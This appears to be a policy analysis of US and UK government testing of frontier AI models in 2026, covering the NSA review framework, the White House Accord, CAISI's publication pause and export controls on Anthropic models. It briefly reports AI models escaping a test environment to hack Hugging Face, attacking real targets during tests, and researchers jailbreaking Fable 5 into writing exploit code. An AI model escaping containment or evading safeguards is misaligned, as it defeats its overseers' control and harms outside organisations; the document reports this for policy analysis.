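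Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems. It also misses what happens inside the company before the test. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Nolan reported that an unreleased model was involved. A review that starts only when a model is ready for launch could come too late to prevent such an incident.

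Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan thought this might restrict the developer's own staff, in which case it might help reduce risky internal use. But it could also refer to government employees, in which case it would protect the company's secrets and do nothing about internal use.

The framework also has no public standard for reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

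The White House has apparently still not published the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still not public, and Conner wrote the same on 13 October. There seems to be no later report of its release.

### Open models and China

The framework excludes open models, which include most of the best Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families. The framework relies on companies wanting to please the American government, so it can do little about companies without that motive.

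The same report quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, who thought the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". That would work against the policy's aim of keeping American AI ahead. But reviewing American open models would not have addressed Chinese ones, for which the administration had considered other tools, including restrictions on hosting them in the United States and a trade blacklist.

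Early review would be especially valuable for open models, because developers cannot recall them after release. Sources told The Daily Signal that the administration might later extend the framework to these models.

### Smaller developers' complaints

Companies that did not attend the briefing had to decide whether to take part without being able to read about the process. Developers of open models could not tell whether they were allowed to submit their models. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the framework would push customers towards closed models that looked "government-approved" despite having no formal approval.

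The complaint about information is justified. A company cannot prepare for a review without knowing what triggers it or what security it must provide, and the companies in the discussions could start preparing earlier. The effect on competition is harder to judge. A small developer that skips a review saves time and money, and it loses customers only if they treat a review as a mark of quality.

That could become more likely if companies were allowed to advertise that their models had completed the 30-day review, which De Mooy suggests as a way to encourage participation. This would give large developers something in return for taking part, but it would also create the label that small developers fear.

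The choice of trusted partners has a more direct effect on competition, because partners can use a new model before their rivals. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration giving a model to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it without published criteria or a list of partners.

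The White House said in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that a hidden evaluation process would not reveal its criteria or the reasoning behind any outcome. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide whether a model meets it, with no technically qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

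If the benchmark is too easy to pass, the government will spend time reviewing harmless models and may delay their release. If it is too hard, or if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, as happened at first at UK AISI in 2024, a dangerous model may reach the public without a review.

The Federation slightly overstates the NSA's control, because the order assigns three departments to build the benchmark. But the NSA's director makes the determination, and the order does not require the other officials to agree. The NSA also spies on foreign governments, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. An outside check would help show that those interests had not influenced a decision.

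The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already do sensitive work for the government. They would review the evaluation standards, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does, which would give the Commerce Department a larger role.

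The research centres do not depend on AI companies for money, and they have staff and buildings suited to secret work. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They could probably spot a badly designed test, but they might be reluctant to accuse an important customer of misusing a test.

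Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, prefers a larger change. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI is a civilian agency, but officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports soon after Trump signed the order.

### The case for secrecy

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark classified, because publishing the tests would help adversaries and any developer who wanted to train a model to pass the tests. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret.

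The framework itself, by contrast, sets out procedures, and the order does not classify it. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official replied that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to the world. The White House was free to withhold the document, but the official's reply does not explain why it should. Officials may have a better reason that they have not given, such as protecting details of how companies secure their models.

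For decades, the US government has published the encryption strength or computing performance at which export controls apply, while keeping its methods for assessing technology classified. De Mooy argues that officials could do the same under the AI framework by publishing the types of ability that trigger a review, the maximum length of the review and its possible outcomes. Under this proposal, developers would also get written reasons for a decision and could appeal to another authority.

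None of this would disclose a test question. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. Whether the rules should be voluntary is debatable, but keeping the whole procedure secret doesn't seem to make anyone safer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The accord concerns the companies' own safeguards, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

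1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and aim to stop models hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

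Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk was the sixth signatory. Reports from September list his company as xAI, while the White House's December statement lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, for the same signature.

The companies that signed the accord only partly overlap with those that have testing agreements with the Commerce Department. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company are in both groups. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no publicly announced testing agreement, so the accord may be the only one of the two that applies to them.

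The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to the accord's text, laws or regulations might eventually follow. Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

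The accord goes further than the 2023 White House commitments by having an auditor and a board committee each examine companies' safety systems. In 2023 companies promised to have their models tested, but no outsider had to check whether their safety systems worked. The accord is weaker on sharing information with governments. The 2023 companies promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and accounts of the accord mention no similar promise, so an auditor could find a serious failure and report it only to the company.

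### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord originally had no dates. The White House assigned the follow-up to an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026) describes the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

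| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

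The first deadline was only four weeks away, but it will probably change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have staff who test models for danger. Hiring an auditor is a bigger step. A company can easily prove that it has hired one, but it will have a harder time proving that the audit was good.

Under the timetable, companies also hire auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards. An auditor who starts in December could help write the standards, and might improve them, but would then be checking work they had helped design. An auditor who waits for the company's standards will have little to audit until February. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

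Each company sets its own minimum standards, so two companies could both meet the January deadline with very different controls. The accord commits them to meeting regularly to develop shared standards, which could narrow the gap. The wording on boards is softer than the rest, as each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

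In their December plans, the companies are to explain how they will monitor the alignment of their models in critical areas and keep them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. These priorities are sensible after the summer's break-ins. The passages Reuters quoted do not mention biological or chemical risks, though the accord covers both.

### Who does what

The three arrangements overlap most on hacking. CAISSI, as CAISI was known by October, tests models' cyber skills under the Commerce Department's agreements. The NSA and its partners assess the same skills under the framework, and companies have promised to monitor them under the accord. Some duplication is useful, because one team may find what another misses. But a company may have to prepare the same model for two groups of government testers, and it is unclear whether the testers share results. The NSA and CISA already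 belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISSI chairs, so the three agencies at least have a way to coordinate.

The government focuses much less on biological risk. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's definition of a covered frontier model. The framework's broader wording might include it, but nobody outside the process can tell. CAISI is therefore the only body publicly known to be responsible for testing unreleased American models for biological dangers, and it can test them only with the company's agreement. If Meta has not signed a testing agreement, the main checks on its models' biological risks may be its own controls and an auditor it hires.

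No agency is clearly assigned to monitor models that companies use internally before launch. The accord comes closest to providing this oversight because it covers training as well as release, but it relies on companies to monitor their own models.

| Task | Commerce agreements | June order and August framework | White House Accord | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess hacking skills | CAISSI, with help from other agencies | NSA, CISA and the Treasury build the benchmark; the NSA director makes the determination | Companies and their auditors | Heavy overlap |
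| Assess biological and chemical risks | CAISSI, with help from other agencies | Outside the order's benchmark; unclear in the framework | Companies and their auditors | Only one known government tester |
| Watch models in internal use | Possible, but no known requirement | Unlikely, because reviewers want launch-ready models | Companies and their auditors | No clear government role |
| Examine open models | CAISSI tests published Chinese models without an agreement | Excluded | No separate provision reported | Little early review |
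| Choose who gets early access | Developer | Developer and government together | Not covered | No published criteria |
| Check companies' safety systems | CAISSI can test safeguards | No known role | Internal teams, auditors and board committees | No common standard yet |
| Follow up on promises | CAISSI, through its contacts with developers | White House | Super Intelligence Force | No penalty for breaking one |

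## Who sees the results, and how independent are the evaluators?

The developer is usually the first to see what government testers found in its model, and it may be the only party outside government that ever does. In the United States, findings also go to national security agencies. The public mostly gets American reports on Chinese models and British reports on American and Chinese models. Both testing bodies answer to politicians, and neither has its own law protecting it. Both also need developers' goodwill, although the British institute has published findings that developers must have disliked.

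### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

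The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not publicly give that reason. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which doesn't explain why one agency should stop publishing.

Rivalry inside the government may also have played a part. The order had just told the Treasury and the security agencies to build a classified benchmark, which some officials thought duplicated CAISI's work. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

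The pause lasted only a few weeks for Chinese models. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after finishing it. Six days later, it published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. NIST also lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and new guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The Associated Press's November report that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) was therefore overstated.

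The instruction may never have covered these reports. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described it as applying to reports on "leading AI models", and officials may have meant only the leading American ones. Nobody has published the instruction.

Outsiders can't tell whether a ban on reports about American models is still in force. CAISI had not published a full report on one since December 2024, eighteen months before the instruction, so the lack of one since June is weak evidence that the ban continues. There is one small sign of greater caution. The GLM-5.2 report gave scores for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name, but the text of the Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which on average completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack.

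CAISI may also have stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, made this complaint in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI is supposed to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI's first DeepSeek report included such a test, but the main findings on GLM-5.2 do not mention the subject, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber skills. The change may have started before June, because censorship was not among the five subjects on which CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 in May.

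Cairncross's office has also declined to release key documents about the White House's unpublished testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The argument over publication

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking the White House to allow publication of findings "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers and support the private evaluators that developers also use. He credited CAISI with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and with exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid them. Budd supported the NSA's new role and wanted it to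 work alongside CAISI.

Budd's case is easiest to accept for Chinese models, because publishing their results harms no American company. All of the letter's specific examples involve such models. Deciding whether to publish results is harder for an American model that its developer shared with the government in confidence.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Families can use the results to choose a car, and companies could use AI test results to choose a model. Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes, such as the two different scores that the 2024 report on o1 gave for the same set of tasks.

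But unlike crash data, an AI evaluation can help an attacker. For example, a criminal could use CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2's weak safeguards against building software attacks to decide which model to download. The criminal could have learned the same thing by trying the model, though, and companies' security teams also learn about the risk from the findings. The danger is greater if a report describes a jailbreak that still works or reveals what officials know about weapons. These are good reasons to leave out details, as the two institutes did with some of their biology results in 2024, but not to withhold every score.

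Officials might have had a better reason for the June pause, which was to protect the secret threshold of hacking ability that the order created. If CAISI published cyber scores for American models and the public learned which of them the NSA had selected for review, outsiders could estimate the threshold. There is no public evidence that officials had this in mind.

The other argument against publication is that developers share more when results stay private. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI's agreements provide for confidential sharing of results. A company that expected its worst results to be published might supply only the finished product, or nothing, and the government would learn less. This argument deserves more weight than the one about attackers, because CAISI can remove dangerous details from a report but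 can't test a model that a developer withholds. However, it is a prediction about how companies behave, and Britain has been testing it.

### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI publishes much more than CAISI about American models, but it has kept many pre-release results private. The public learned about its test of Google's Gemini Ultra from the press.

Some results appear long after the test. For example, when the AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models in 2026, it also drew on internal tests from 2025. It named both Chinese models, explained that it chose them as candidates for the most cyber-capable open model when they were released, and announced that it would test Kimi K3 next. Announcing a test in advance is useful because readers will notice if the results never appear.

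The table shows how long the two governments took to publish some of their results.

| Model | Published by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Both institutes | Four weeks after release |
| OpenAI's o1 | Both institutes | 13 days after release |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 days after release |
| Kimi K3 | Both institutes | Seven days after release |
| GPT-6 Astra, behaviour tests | UK AISI | 25 days after OpenAI unveiled it |
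| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy test | UK AISI | About two weeks after launch |

The institutes published all their results for American models after launch, so customers could not use them on the first day. The delay may be a condition of early access, or writing a report may take a few weeks. CAISI took longest to publish its results on GLM-5.2, a model it could download without permission, so a long delay does not by itself show that a developer interfered. The Kimi K3 assessment was the most timely. It came out four days before Moonshot AI's own deadline for releasing the weights, while organisations could still prepare for a release that nobody could undo.

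Whether a developer may review a British report before publication, or object to it, probably depends on its agreement with the institute, and those agreements are not public. The institutes did share their 2024 results with Anthropic and OpenAI before each release. Google DeepMind's research memorandum provides for joint publications, and a company presumably has to approve any paper its own researchers co-wrote.

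It would be reasonable to let developers correct factual errors or remove trade secrets, but letting them remove embarrassing results would make the published reports misleading. UK AISI could show whether this happens, without publishing any contract, by stating in each report whether the developer saw a draft and what it asked to change.

### Who runs the American center

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) cites anonymous Washington Post sources who said the White House forced Burns out over concerns about the time spent at Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

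The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose somebody else while Burns was still in the hiring process. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Both accounts could be true, because the department could have changed its mind after the White House told it to.

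The new director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In May, he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, Axios reported. A month later, the administration told the center to stop publishing its measurements, and Fall resigned in July.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). But the department's April statement introduced Fall as "the next Director", and the passage that Mitchell quoted did not mention a time limit. Khanna's letter calls the departure a resignation in one place and an ousting by the White House in another. Nobody seems to have published evidence that the White House forced Fall out.

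Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the center's acting director while still running the rest of NIST. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press reported that the center still did not have one.

By then two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, had a growing role at the center. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited them around April to manage it jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026). If they accepted at the time, Cairncross was already one of the center's managers, at the Commerce Department's invitation, when he helped to stop its reports in June.

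The October story also revealed a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

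The administration says the move is meant to improve coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This explanation has some merit. Transformer reported that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the June decision to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities, but people with better access to the president made the decision. Testers might have more influence if they worked more closely with those people. Some of the people the Associated Press interviewed also thought the move could bring the center more money.

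The White House could get the center's findings sooner by asking for copies, without managing the people who write them. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public example of anyone altering a finding, but there is known interference in who leads the center and what it may publish.

Those two powers are enough to cause problems. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report in 2025, Lutnick drew much stronger conclusions from it than the evidence supported, but anyone could compare his claims with the evaluators' own cautions. If the report had stayed private, the public would have had only his account.

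A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make the center permanent by law. Transformer argued that this would help protect it from political influence. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within the department. Some members of the House have discussed moving the center to the departments of Energy, War or State instead, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing products for danger.

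A permanent legal basis would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not stop the White House from replacing a director after four days or blocking a report. To prevent that, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term, or require the center to publish its reports, with exceptions for classified and commercially sensitive material. Moving the center to the Department of War would bring it closer to weapons experts, but also to an agency that wants to use the models itself.

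### How the British institute is protected

UK AISI has little more legal protection than its American counterpart. It is part of a government department, and since July 2026 it has belonged to the same office as Downing Street. Parliament has not established it in statute, so a prime minister could stop it from publishing without changing any law.

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute work under the Civil Service Code, which requires officials to be objective and politically impartial. They should not change a finding to suit a minister, but the minister can normally decide whether the government releases it.

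The institute also has close ties to the rest of government. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer also reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Transformer treated these ties as a source of influence, and they probably are. Similar ties in Washington have led critics to worry about political control, and there is no obvious reason why that worry should not apply to Britain too.

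The institute has been more independent in practice than its legal position suggests. British ministers have not publicly ordered it to stop reporting on models, and its leadership did not change twice in three months over the summer. It also published its directors' stark letter to the prime minister in November.

That letter was a weak test of the institute's independence, though, because Burnham agreed with it and used it to support his call for an international compact. A harder test would be whether the institute published a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious flaw in the Claude-based assistant that Anthropic is helping to build for GOV.UK. There is no public example of the institute publishing something that ministers wanted to suppress.

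### Staff who come from the companies

Testing a frontier model requires people who know how developers build one, and most of those people have worked for a developer. Paul Christiano of the American center once worked at OpenAI. Between them, UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators like these may still have friends at their former companies and might want to work there again.

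Both countries have general rules on conflicts of interest. In the United States, a criminal law (18 U.S.C. § 208) bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, which would normally rule out testing a model while owning a large stake in its developer. Ethics rules also restrict officials from working on matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency gives permission. In Britain, the government can delay a departing official's next job or put conditions on it.

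These rules deal well with shares and recent employers. They are less effective when a tester hopes to join OpenAI in three years and wants to avoid offending the company. Banning such moves would probably do more harm than good, because the institutes already struggle to match private salaries and few researchers would take a job that barred them from working at an AI company afterward. A more practical approach would be to prevent any single tester from deciding how a report describes a former employer, and to involve people from outside the industry, as the American center does by bringing in experts from other agencies.

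If Burns was removed to deal with a conflict of interest, removal was a poor way to do it. Keeping a recent Anthropic employee away from decisions about Anthropic's models would have been reasonable. But the reports connect the removal to the administration's quarrel with the company, and the center employed Christiano despite his past at OpenAI. A researcher might conclude that someone can lose a job for having worked at the wrong company, which gives the center's staff a political reason to be careful about what they write.

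Developers also publicly support the institutes. A week before the June pause became known, OpenAI called on the government to strengthen CAISI. OpenAI may sincerely want a capable tester, and having one also helps it argue against having many state regulators. But a small agency short of money has a reason to value the support of a powerful company whose products it tests.

### Do evaluators soften their findings?

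A developer can refuse to provide its next model, and an institute without early access loses much of its purpose. An institute might therefore avoid or soften harsh findings to keep its access. If this happens often, the harshest reports will probably be about companies whose models the institute can get without permission.

CAISI's publications fit that pattern. It has written at length about the weaknesses of Chinese models that anyone can download, but has published no full report on an American model since 2024. However, the AI Action Plan directed it to publish on Chinese models, and its agreements keep American results confidential. Those two constraints would produce the same pattern even if its private reports to American companies were harshly critical.

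Early evidence suggests that the institutes were willing to publish unfavourable findings despite relying on developers' voluntary cooperation. In November 2024, less than three months after Anthropic signed its first agreement, the US and UK institutes reported that testers could routinely get round the safeguards on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute had only two signatories at the time, so losing one would have been a serious setback.

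UK AISI's conduct in 2026 is stronger evidence of independence. On 28 September it published critical findings on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour that did not fit well with OpenAI's own account of the model. OpenAI still gave the institute a pre-release version of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The Zero Energy results that followed were alarming, but they are less useful for judging an evaluator's independence. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as a critical cyber risk, and a high score on a hacking test also advertises a model's ability. Findings about weak safeguards or bad behaviour are a better guide, because a company gains nothing from them.

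The companies' documents also suggest that the British testers are frank in private. Transformer found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI, but none from CAISI. This doesn't show that CAISI went easy on the companies. It may have found nothing new because it has far fewer staff, or the companies may have left its findings out.

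Anthropic's refusal in September to give the British institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 is the best evidence that evaluators have reason to fear losing access to models. The refusal came within two months of an incident that embarrassed both the company and the institute, in which an earlier Mythos model attacked real targets during a British test. The timing does not show that the incident led to the refusal. Anthropic might equally have worried about the institute's security or wanted to release the model quickly. But other developers could see that a company could refuse the institute access and still launch its product.

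The institute's later reports show no sign that the refusal made it less willing to criticize, since the critical findings on GPT-6 Astra came out the same month. Subtler softening would be harder to spot. An institute could choose easier tests, leave a bad result out of a summary, or delay publishing a finding until a newer model had made it irrelevant. Outside evaluators could check for this by repeating some of the published tests, and the institutes could help by listing every test they ran on a model, including those whose results they withhold.

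Judging by the public record, UK AISI's dependence on developers does not seem to have made it timid, or at least not very timid. The American center's staff may be as blunt with OpenAI and Anthropic as they have been with DeepSeek, but only the companies and the agencies that receive the findings would know.

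## How voluntary is participation, and what would a legal duty change?

No developer is known to have been penalized for refusing a government test. But in June 2026 the US government restricted who could use two companies' newest models, once by order and once by request, even though both companies were already working with its testers. Testing is voluntary, but an American company can no longer be sure that it can decide when to release a model.

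The European Union and several American states now have laws for frontier AI developers. Of the main ones, only the EU's gives officials a right to examine a model, and it does not require a government test before release.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

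Three days later, on a Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everybody.

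The government had learned that Amazon researchers could prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

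Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the same regime lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

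The order's legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that under the bureau's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software was not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that a user who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has "released" its technology to that person. The military-intelligence rule also names particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.

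Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the authority was at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count. That argument is stronger for controlling dangerous answers than for banning all foreign use, which would also cover harmless requests, such as a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet.

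An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little reason to settle the question.

### How the order ended

On 26 June the department relaxed the order by letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick explained in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

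Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised designated government partners wider early access to its major models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research.

Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, had asked whether the government might use early access under Trump's June executive order to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. In Anthropic's case, officials obtained concessions through export controls instead. The company had its own reasons to offer more testing, and it was already doing some of what it promised. But it made its new commitments on future models under threat, so "voluntary" describes them poorly.

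CAISI's role is puzzling. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. But Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such evaluations. CAISI has not published its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence supported the order.

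### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

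The Trump administration's request to limit the GPT-5.6 rollout had no legal basis and didn't need one, because OpenAI agreed. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or to be limited to around 20 partners at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI supplied names and officials responded to them. In a memo quoted in CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026), Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

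The limited release began on 26 June. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public release. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, after a 13-day delay.

The White House rejected the phrase "green light". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted an official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order's clause against compulsory licensing. But Lutnick had spoken to Altman before the launch, and sources told Tom's Hardware that he warned Altman against releasing the model without approval from government agencies. Ignoring that warning would have been risky for OpenAI, which had just seen a competitor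 lose two products overnight.

OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. But the company accepted the restrictions as the quickest route to a wider launch.

This is the closest that a government test is known to have come to delaying an American release. But the restrictions came before the extra testing, and there is no public evidence that CAISI found anything that would have justified a longer delay.

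### Is review compulsory in practice?

The argument that participation is mandatory in practice, or nearly so, rests on the possible consequences of refusing. A legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, argues that participation under the June order may prove close to "de facto mandatory" because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* adds that companies that hold or want government contracts may find that review is an unofficial requirement.

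The best support for this argument is Kessler's testimony at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. Kessler still called the path voluntary, but the reply came very close to a threat.

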